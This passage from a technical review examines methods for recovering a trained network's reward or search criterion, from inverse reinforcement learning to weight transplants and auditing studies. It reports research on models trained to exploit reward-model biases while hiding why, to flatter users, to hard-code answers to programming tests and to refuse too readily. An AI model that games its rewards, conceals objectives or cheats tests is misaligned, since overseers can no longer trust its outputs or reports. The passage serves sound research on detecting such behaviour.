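They also tried assuming that the reward depended on pairs of neurons, or only on the total number firing. All three assumptions produced rewards that matched the true one reasonably well over the states the network visited. But when the team raised the coding cost and optimized the network again, the reward based on the total number didn't predict the new activity, while the other two did. A reward can therefore fit well under the original conditions and still fail to predict activity under new ones.

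The researchers also used the inferred reward to predict the effects of other changes. Removing the connections between distant neurons should produce two uncoordinated blocks of activity. Forcing two neurons to fire constantly should hold the block in one place. For the 8-neuron network, they predicted how the remaining neurons would respond after one died, and the predictions improved with more data.

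These predictions assume that the network adapts to each change by optimizing the same reward again. A brain may do this, but a trained artificial network has fixed weights. If an experimenter deleted a channel from the DRC, the other channels would adapt only with further training, and the training reward would drive that adaptation. A successful prediction would then show that the inferred reward resembles the training reward, but not that the network uses either one to compare plans.

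The method also assumes that the network is already optimal, and Chalk and colleagues warn that the results could be misleading if it is only approximately optimal. Two neurons might fire together because of an accident of wiring that serves no purpose, and the formula would still return a reward for agreeing. Applying the method to the DRC would raise another problem. The DRC's updates are deterministic, so the conditional probabilities would be 0 or 1, and the formula would give an infinitely negative reward to every pattern the network never produces.

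### Linking a reward to recorded neurons

Another approach is to infer the reward from behaviour and then look for it in neural activity. *NeuRL* (Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues, 2022) studied rats that had to hold down a lever for 1.6 seconds, until they felt a vibration, and then release it within 0.6 seconds to get sugar water. The study divided each trial into 0.2-second steps and treated each step as a choice between holding and releasing. It calculated a reward for each action from how often a rat released at each step.

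The calculated reward reproduced the rats' release times exactly, but the method can reproduce any pattern of release times, so the match isn't evidence that the rats had such a reward.

The team then trained a neural network to predict the reward from the activity of 30 neurons in one rat and 33 in another, along with the time since the trial began. They used the predicted rewards to forecast when each rat would release the lever in held-out trials. The forecasts matched the exact time step in 36% of trials for the first rat and 44% for the second. A neural network that predicted the action directly from the same inputs was right in 21% and 34%.

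They also simulated silencing neurons that connect an area for planning movements to one for carrying them out. The model predicted slower releases if the neurons were silent after the vibration, and no delay if they were silent earlier. Inhibiting these neurons in four other rats produced the same pattern.

The neurons therefore carry information about when the rat will act, and the model captured some of their influence on that timing. But Kalweit and colleagues fixed the reward before they looked at the neurons. A neuron that only prepared the paw to move would help predict a reward for releasing the lever. Similarly, the agent's representation of the simulated human's mood in Wichers's apple game could be mistaken for a preference.

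### Taking a reconstructed reward apart

Researchers can reconstruct a language model's reward as a separate neural network and then examine that network's activations. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *IR3* to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a model might write long answers because its reward model favours length.

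They compared a language model after reinforcement learning with the same model before it. For each prompt, they took one response from the tuned model and four from the original, and trained a network with 98 million parameters to give the tuned model's response the highest score. If the tuned model had maximized a reward while staying close to the original, as is common in this kind of training, the score should approach

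R(y) = log[π_tuned(y) / π_original(y)] + c

where π(y) is the probability that a model gives response y, and c depends only on the prompt. A response that training made three times as likely gets a score of log 3 ≈ 1.1, plus c.

To test the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and known rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and both ranked the same response higher in 84% to 88% of pairs. The team then trained the original model on the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 chose the new model's responses over the tuned model's 46% to 49% of the time, close to an even split.

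Next, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the reconstruction's last layer before the score. Since the score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, they could split it into contributions from individual features. They then looked for features that contributed unusually strongly to the score on a small set of responses already labelled as reward hacking. For a model that wrote overly long answers, they found 22 features, for patterns such as repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding. For a model that refused too many requests, they found 19, including features for refusal phrases and hedging.

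The combined contribution of these features distinguished hacked responses from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward model's score. The team also trained the overcautious model further, penalizing the features they had found. It then refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and 91.2% of harmful ones, up from 89.8%.

However, Beigi and colleagues found these features in the reconstruction and didn't look for them in the language model. The reconstruction learned from finished responses, so its features are whatever helped it recognize the tuned model's writing. It would need a feature for caveats whether the tuned model produces them because it predicts that caveats earn approval or because training made certain phrases habitual. The later training doesn't settle which is true, since a penalty on caveats would reduce them in either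 case.

Researchers could connect the two networks by looking for a matching feature in the language model's activations and suppressing it while the model writes. If the caveats disappeared, the feature would at least help cause them. It would count as part of a search criterion only if it also affected which of several candidate responses the model ranks highest.

The formula for R also shows that the reconstructed reward follows behaviour closely. Anyone with both models' weights could calculate the log ratio directly for any response. The reconstruction makes the log ratio easier to divide into features, but it adds no evidence about how the tuned model works. Because c is unknown for every prompt, the reward can be used to compare two responses to the same prompt but not to compare the prompts themselves.

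### Inferring what the agent expects

All these methods need predictions of what each action leads to, and a wrong prediction changes the inferred reward. The values of 10.3 and 10.4 at the start of the short route imply a reward of -0.1 for the first step. But if the agent wrongly expects the next state to have a value of 10.5, the implied reward is -0.2.

Recent work has tried to recover an agent's expectations about the results of its actions. Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the transitions in the Bellman equation as known and solves for the reward. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) instead solves for the transitions, given the reward. Its method, P-learning, starts with a guess about where each action leads and adjusts it until the agent's action values satisfy the equation.

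A single goal may not provide enough information to recover the transitions. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, a square's value depends on its distance from the exit, so two squares at the same distance have the same value. An agent trained to reach several goals has a separate set of values for each one, and distances to several places can identify a square. In small mazes, one goal was enough to recover the transitions almost perfectly when moves were deterministic. The experiments used 4 goals when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could teleport.

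P-learning also worked well on a simulated arm with two joints. The agent had learned to reach only 4 positions, and its action values were inaccurate, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the recovered transitions had an error of only 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These did nearly as well as possible on goals the agent had never been given, such as moving the joints at a certain speed.

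In a second task, one agent learned to drive a car to certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The models that P-learning recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true physics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can contain nearly the same model of the world. But some of the error the two models share could come from P-learning rather than from the agents.

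If agents with different objectives share a world model, finding that model won't reveal which objective an agent has. But researchers could recover the model from action values for goals they know, then use it to infer the reward behind a value function they don't understand. This would require an agent that learns action values for several such goals, which the Sokoban networks don't.

Other studies use the term "world model" more loosely or for something different. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) changes one detail of a scene in Crafter, a survival game, and records how the agent's value estimate responds. The response shows that the agent has learned that the detail matters for future reward, but it doesn't show where the agent expects each action to lead. *General agents contain world models* (2025) aims to recover the environment's actual transitions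 from an agent's goals and policy. Inferring a reward correctly would instead require the model the agent uses to choose its actions, including that model's mistakes.

### What a trained planner would require

A search of preprints found no study that recovered a trained planner's search criterion by applying inverse reinforcement learning to its activations. The search didn't cover online forums, where some interpretability research first appears.

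To apply inverse reinforcement learning to a network's activity, researchers would have to decide what counts as a state, an action and a choice inside the network. *Learning to select computations* (2017) offers one possibility by treating thinking as a decision problem. The state is what the agent currently believes, each action is a computation, and the reward is the improvement in the final decision minus a penalty for computing. In the DRC, the state might be the board and all the partial paths, and an action might be extending one of those paths by a square.

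Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't suit the DRC's internal activity well, because the same kernels run at every square on every tick, with no selection of which path to extend. The inferred reward would also combine a preference between plans with a penalty for the computation needed to find them. If a network stopped extending a long path, its objective might favour short paths, or stopping might only save time.

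A simpler set-up models only the selection between candidates, which is closer to how Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer. The state is the board plus the complete or partial paths under consideration, and the action is the network's selection of one path over the others. Researchers could describe each path by features such as its length, its number of turns and the number of squares left to complete it, then use the maximum entropy algorithm to find the weights that best predict which path the network selects.

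Researchers would have to record the losing paths as well as the winning ones, including those the network drops after a tick or two, and leave out any the network couldn't have followed. To check that a path was a real option, they could strengthen its activations slightly and see whether the network then chooses that path and solves the level.

It is also unclear when the DRC makes a choice, because its winner-takes-all mechanism settles each square separately over several ticks. Researchers could define the choice as the moment when one path's activations fall below some threshold, but they should check that the result doesn't depend much on the threshold.

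Even with these definitions, the algorithm would infer the wrong criterion if it were given the wrong features. Suppose that in ordinary levels the shorter of two paths wins 95% of the time and is typically 6 squares shorter. If length were the only feature, the algorithm would infer a penalty of about 0.49 per square and predict that a 7-square path beats a 13-square one 95% of the time. Yet in the level that Taufeeque and colleagues prepared, the 13-square path won when both paths had two squares left to build. The researchers would have to think to include building time as a feature, and they would need many prepared levels like this one, in which length and building time vary independently.

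Researchers might instead try to calculate a reward directly from the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues note that these activations resemble action values, since they assign a score to a move at each square, but don't appear to match a discounted or penalized reward. Suppose a path grows backwards from a target and its activation fades from 0.9 to 0.8 over one square. If researchers treated these numbers as undiscounted values, the Bellman equation would give a reward of 0.8 - 0.9 = -0.1 for the step. This equals the penalty in FAR.AI's training reward, but here it would only reflect how the signal fades.

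The maximum entropy algorithm also assumes that the planner's preference for a plan grows exponentially with the plan's reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) suggests learning the planner from data instead. One version trains a neural network to predict the agent's policy from a known reward, then works backwards through that network to infer an unknown reward. To apply this to trained planners, researchers would first need networks whose search criteria they already knew and that selected plans in much the same way as the network under study.

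## Testing the methods on networks whose objective is known

Researchers can try to produce networks with a known objective by choosing what to train them for. They can train copies of a network for different rewards and compare the weights, hoping the differences show where the objective is stored. They can also plant an objective in a network and test whether a method finds it. In both cases, they still need evidence that the network adopted the objective they trained it for.

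### Subtracting one objective from another

*Trying to isolate objectives*, an early post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes an attempt at the first approach. The author trained an agent on one reward for a long time, so that more training would teach it little about its environment. The author then trained it on a different reward in the same environment. If A and B are the weights before and after this second round, the update is

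U = B - A

Since the agent already understood its environment, U might mostly record the change of objective.

This would work for a network that stores its objective separately and works out its actions from that objective and its knowledge of the world. But the second round of training also changed the agent's policy directly. The author suspects it may have changed the network's knowledge too, for example by making the network represent some parts of the environment in more detail. U therefore mixed several kinds of change.

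The author next subtracted the update from the original weights, giving A - U, to see if the agent would avoid the second reward. The subtraction damaged the agent's general competence, so the author briefly retrained it on the first reward. The agent then showed no visible tendency to avoid the second reward.

Applying the opposite of a weight update doesn't always have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent's attraction to coins is the product of two weights. Training raises both from 0.1 to 1, so the attraction rises from 0.01 to 1. Subtracting the update from the original weights makes both of them -0.8, and their product is 0.64. The agent would be much more attracted to coins than it was before training.

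One proposal is to train many copies of the network on unrelated rewards and average their updates, so that the irrelevant changes cancel out. A plain average might cancel the relevant changes too, because one reward could raise a weight that another lowers. Averaging the sizes of the changes would avoid this, but it would also pick out weights that change during any training. Training another copy further on the original reward could help identify those weights.

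### Transplanting goals in Craftax

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a more successful comparison, using an agent that plays Craftax, a game resembling a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns a reward for each new achievement. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for 1 billion steps.

Many achievements in Craftax depend on others. A pickaxe requires a crafting table, for example, and a crafting table requires wood. An agent that planned ahead might therefore represent its next goal. The author trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes on the raw observation. Adding the probes' directions to the activations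 didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

The author concludes that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals. The probe results are weak evidence for this, because the player's surroundings and inventory often make the next goal obvious. A baseline probe can then do well whether or not the agent represents the goal. A better test would use only moments when similar observations lead to different achievements. The failed attempt at steering is stronger evidence, but the agent could still represent its goals in a way that linear probes miss.

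The author then looked for goals in the weights. He or she first fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps on 12 new rewards, such as rewards for killing cows, making torches, gathering coal or placing stone on water. A penalty on changes to the weights kept each copy close to the original. The author then ranked the weights by how much they had changed and transplanted the most-changed ones into the original agent.

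Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the fine-tuned copy did. Three further results suggest that these weights really are connected to the rewards:

- When the author fine-tuned five copies on the same reward in different random levels, many of the same weights were among the most changed in all five. By chance, there should have been almost none.
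- Similar tasks, such as killing zombies and killing skeletons, changed many of the same weights.
- After a transplant of the weights for two rewards at once, the agent usually pursued both.

But these weights may not control a search. The agent already had reasons to do everything the new rewards required. Ten of the tasks are useful steps in the normal game, and placing stone on water or lava helps the agent get around. So fine-tuning may have only strengthened existing habits. For example, an agent that sometimes attacks cows could earn a high score by attacking every cow it sees, without comparing any plans.

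The author similarly reads the results as evidence of reflexes that are tied to particular goals and that training can strengthen. The transplanted weights might evaluate how attractive each action is for a goal, but the author thinks any such evaluation is an immediate association, not a long-term plan. Retargeting a search would also require a common set of weights that could be pointed at any target, and the experiment found none.

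A stricter test would reward the agent for something it has never had a reason to do, such as carrying wood to the edge of a lake. A small transplant might be enough to give the new goal to an agent with a general search, whereas an agent with only reflexes would have to learn a new reflex, which would probably require larger changes.

### Building networks with known rewards

In a short talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) described a programme at FAR.AI for testing probes. The researchers would build small networks with a reward inside them, see whether probes could find it, and then try the probes on more realistic networks. The results would in turn help them design better test networks. Garriga-Alonso expected a planning network to contain candidate plans and an evaluation of each one.

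It was very easy to find out how the first test networks planned, and Garriga-Alonso came to see them as unrealistic. The programme therefore trained a DRC to play Sokoban. FAR.AI later released that network for research on learned objectives.

The DRC is more realistic, but researchers know only its training reward, not its search criterion. Most of the probes that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on it had little effect on the agent's behaviour when used for interventions. The team failed to find plan values, but the DRC may not contain any. The same failure in a network with planted plan values would have shown that the probes didn't work.

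InterpBench, a 2024 project listed on FAR.AI's page for Adrià Garriga-Alonso, is a collection of transformers with known circuits. Its method assigns parts of a network to steps of a known algorithm, then trains the network so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching step. Researchers could use this method to train a network that scores several routes and takes the best one, which would give them a known search criterion for testing probes.

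### Auditing a model that exploits its graders

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers secretly gave a language model an objective, and four teams tried to discover it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. The first group invented 52 of these biases, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the biases were real, then trained it to exploit some of them and never to admit why.

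The model also exploited biases that this training hadn't covered. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to what the model had learned, reward models favour them. So the model was probably not just repeating separate habits. It could have been aiming for high scores or acting like the AI systems described in its training documents, some of which explicitly discussed AIs with this objective. To tell which, researchers would need to teach the model about a bias without describing any AI that exploits it.

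All four teams could question the model, and three also had a representative part of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

In the fastest success, which took 90 minutes, one researcher gave the model a prompt about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active. Those features led the researcher to training documents about the biases. Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data, using the same prompt, worked just as well for finding the documents, so this success didn't depend on uncovering anything hidden in the model.

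Another experiment gives better evidence that the features are useful. When the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, a semantic search using the recipe returned only other recipes. But the sparse autoencoder showed that features for reward-model biases were active, and turning them on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

Even so, these features could represent the model's belief about what reward models like rather than its aim of pleasing them. Suppressing either the belief or the aim should remove the chocolate. To tell the two apart, the experimenters could ask the model for a recipe that reward models would score badly. A model trying to help the user would need the same belief to leave the chocolate out.

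### Checking that the model adopted the objective

An audit's answer key is correct only if training instilled the intended objective. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that this can depend on the training method. They taught Llama 3.3 70B about the same biases, then trained it to exploit all but five of them. They tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated responses that exploited the biases, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learned to prefer responses that exploited more biases over those that exploited fewer.

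The DPO model also exploited the five held-out biases, while the model that learned by imitation generalized poorly to them and may have learned mostly separate habits. An auditor who reported that the imitation model had no overall objective might be right, but would get no credit if the answer key listed the objective the researchers intended.

The team also found a sparse autoencoder feature in the DPO model that was active when the model exploited a bias, for example by quoting a country's population or adding unnecessary decimal places. The same feature was active on the training documents about the biases. In the original Llama, it was active mainly on scientific and technical text, including text about machine learning. The team takes this as a sign that the different behaviours share a mechanism. But a feature that only detected that the model had exploited a bias would show the same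 pattern, so the evidence would be stronger if suppressing the feature stopped the behaviour.

### Finding the topic of training

Training can also leave side effects that make a planted objective unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or loving cats. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across passages.

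They translated the average differences into related words, and also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the effects of fine-tuning. With this addition, one of the baking models responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about the science of cakes.

The team then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original model. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, although it could use 50 prompts. The first agent also identified many specific details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

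Identifying the broad purpose often meant finding only the topic of the training data. For a model with false beliefs about baking, an answer was close enough if it said that the training was about baking. For one of the models that gave risky financial advice, the activation differences produced words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". A model trained to give cautious advice might well produce many of the same words, so they don't show how the model chooses between two investments.

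Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by shifting all of them towards baking. To test this, the team removed the activation difference from three models. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. General chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace. When the team mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent could no longer reliably identify more than the topic of the fine-tuning data.

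The DRC learned its objective from hundreds of thousands of varied levels, so it probably doesn't have a trace of this kind. Researchers also can't subtract an original version that lacks the objective, because there isn't one. They could compare the DRC with an earlier stage of its training, but it would have been learning to plan while it learned the objective.

### Finding the rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools can reveal the rule behind a model's decisions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. For each copy, a randomly generated decision tree determined the correct answer using one to four of those pieces. An AI agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, along with a tool's output for those cases, and had to predict the copy's other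 decisions. The topic was obvious from the questions, so knowing it didn't help the agent.

For models that hadn't learned to explain themselves, the agent predicted 75.0% of the decisions correctly without any tool. Two gradient methods, which estimate how much each piece of information affects the output, raised this to 77.9% and 79.7%. With the other tools, including sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, the agent predicted between 73.3% and 74.9% correctly. When models had learned to explain their decisions honestly, reading the explanations worked better than any tool, at 81.8%.

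To find out why most tools didn't help, the team measured what determined the scores the tools gave each piece of information. Whether the information was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores for the best gradient method, but only about 2% for the logit lens, which applies a model's output stage to its intermediate activations. For the logit lens, which piece of information was being scored, such as the car's colour, explained 47%. The logit lens therefore showed mostly what the model was reading about and little of what affected the decision.

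When the rule used four pieces of information, no method predicted more than 61% of decisions correctly. Finding a search criterion is likely to be harder, because the criterion has to rank plans that the network forms itself, while these rules only map facts to an answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 more complicated behaviours in 56 models. The behaviours included flattering users and opposing AI regulation. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the tested model to continue, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

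Tools that read or changed activations were less useful, and their value depended on the target's training. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then learned to hide it by imitating examples. They made little difference for models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations. They lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points for models with more effective training in concealment.

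Sometimes a tool revealed the right topic and the agent still missed the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and didn't discover the cheating.

### How the training method affects the test

The same planted behaviour can be easy or hard to find, depending on how a model learned it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three quirks, such as preferring Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

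One of the tools tested, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations. It led to the correct quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time for models trained to imitate the responses of a model that already had the quirk. The figure fell to 10.8% when a model learned the quirk during its general preference training, which is closer to how an unintended objective might arise. Tests on narrowly trained models therefore probably make interpretability tools look better than they would be in practice.

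Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably make the quirks harder to find, although Minder and colleagues had found that it did. Across eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

Narrow training can also make a planted behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models with the same three quirks. The logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Wang and colleagues also used DPO to retrain 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando*, and the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most.

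To limit the damage, they suggest averaging a model's weights with those of its original:

W = (1 - q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

Setting q to 1 keeps all of the planted behaviour and all of the damage, and setting it to 0 removes both. Researchers can look for a value in between that keeps most of the behaviour and most of the original abilities.

### Planting a criterion in a planner

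The language model audits don't test for an internal search. A model can flatter users or add chocolate to recipes without comparing alternatives, and an auditor can identify either behaviour without knowing how the model produces it.

A closer test could use the DRC. Researchers could fine-tune one copy with a penalty for every move the player makes and another with a penalty only for pushes. They could then test both copies on the kind of level described earlier, in which the route with fewer pushes takes more moves. If the first copy doesn't choose the route with fewer moves and the second the route with fewer pushes, the training hasn't given them the intended preferences.

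Other researchers, who didn't know which copy was which, would then examine the weights and activations. They could use only levels in which both copies behave identically, so they couldn't infer the preferences from the moves. They would then predict which route each copy would take in new levels where the two preferences conflict. Replacing the kernels that extend paths in one copy with those from the other could show whether the preference lies in how the network extends paths.

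The test should also include a network with no search criterion, to check for false positives. This could be a small network without memory that has learned to imitate the first copy's moves on easy levels. The researchers would first have to check that it hadn't also learned to search.
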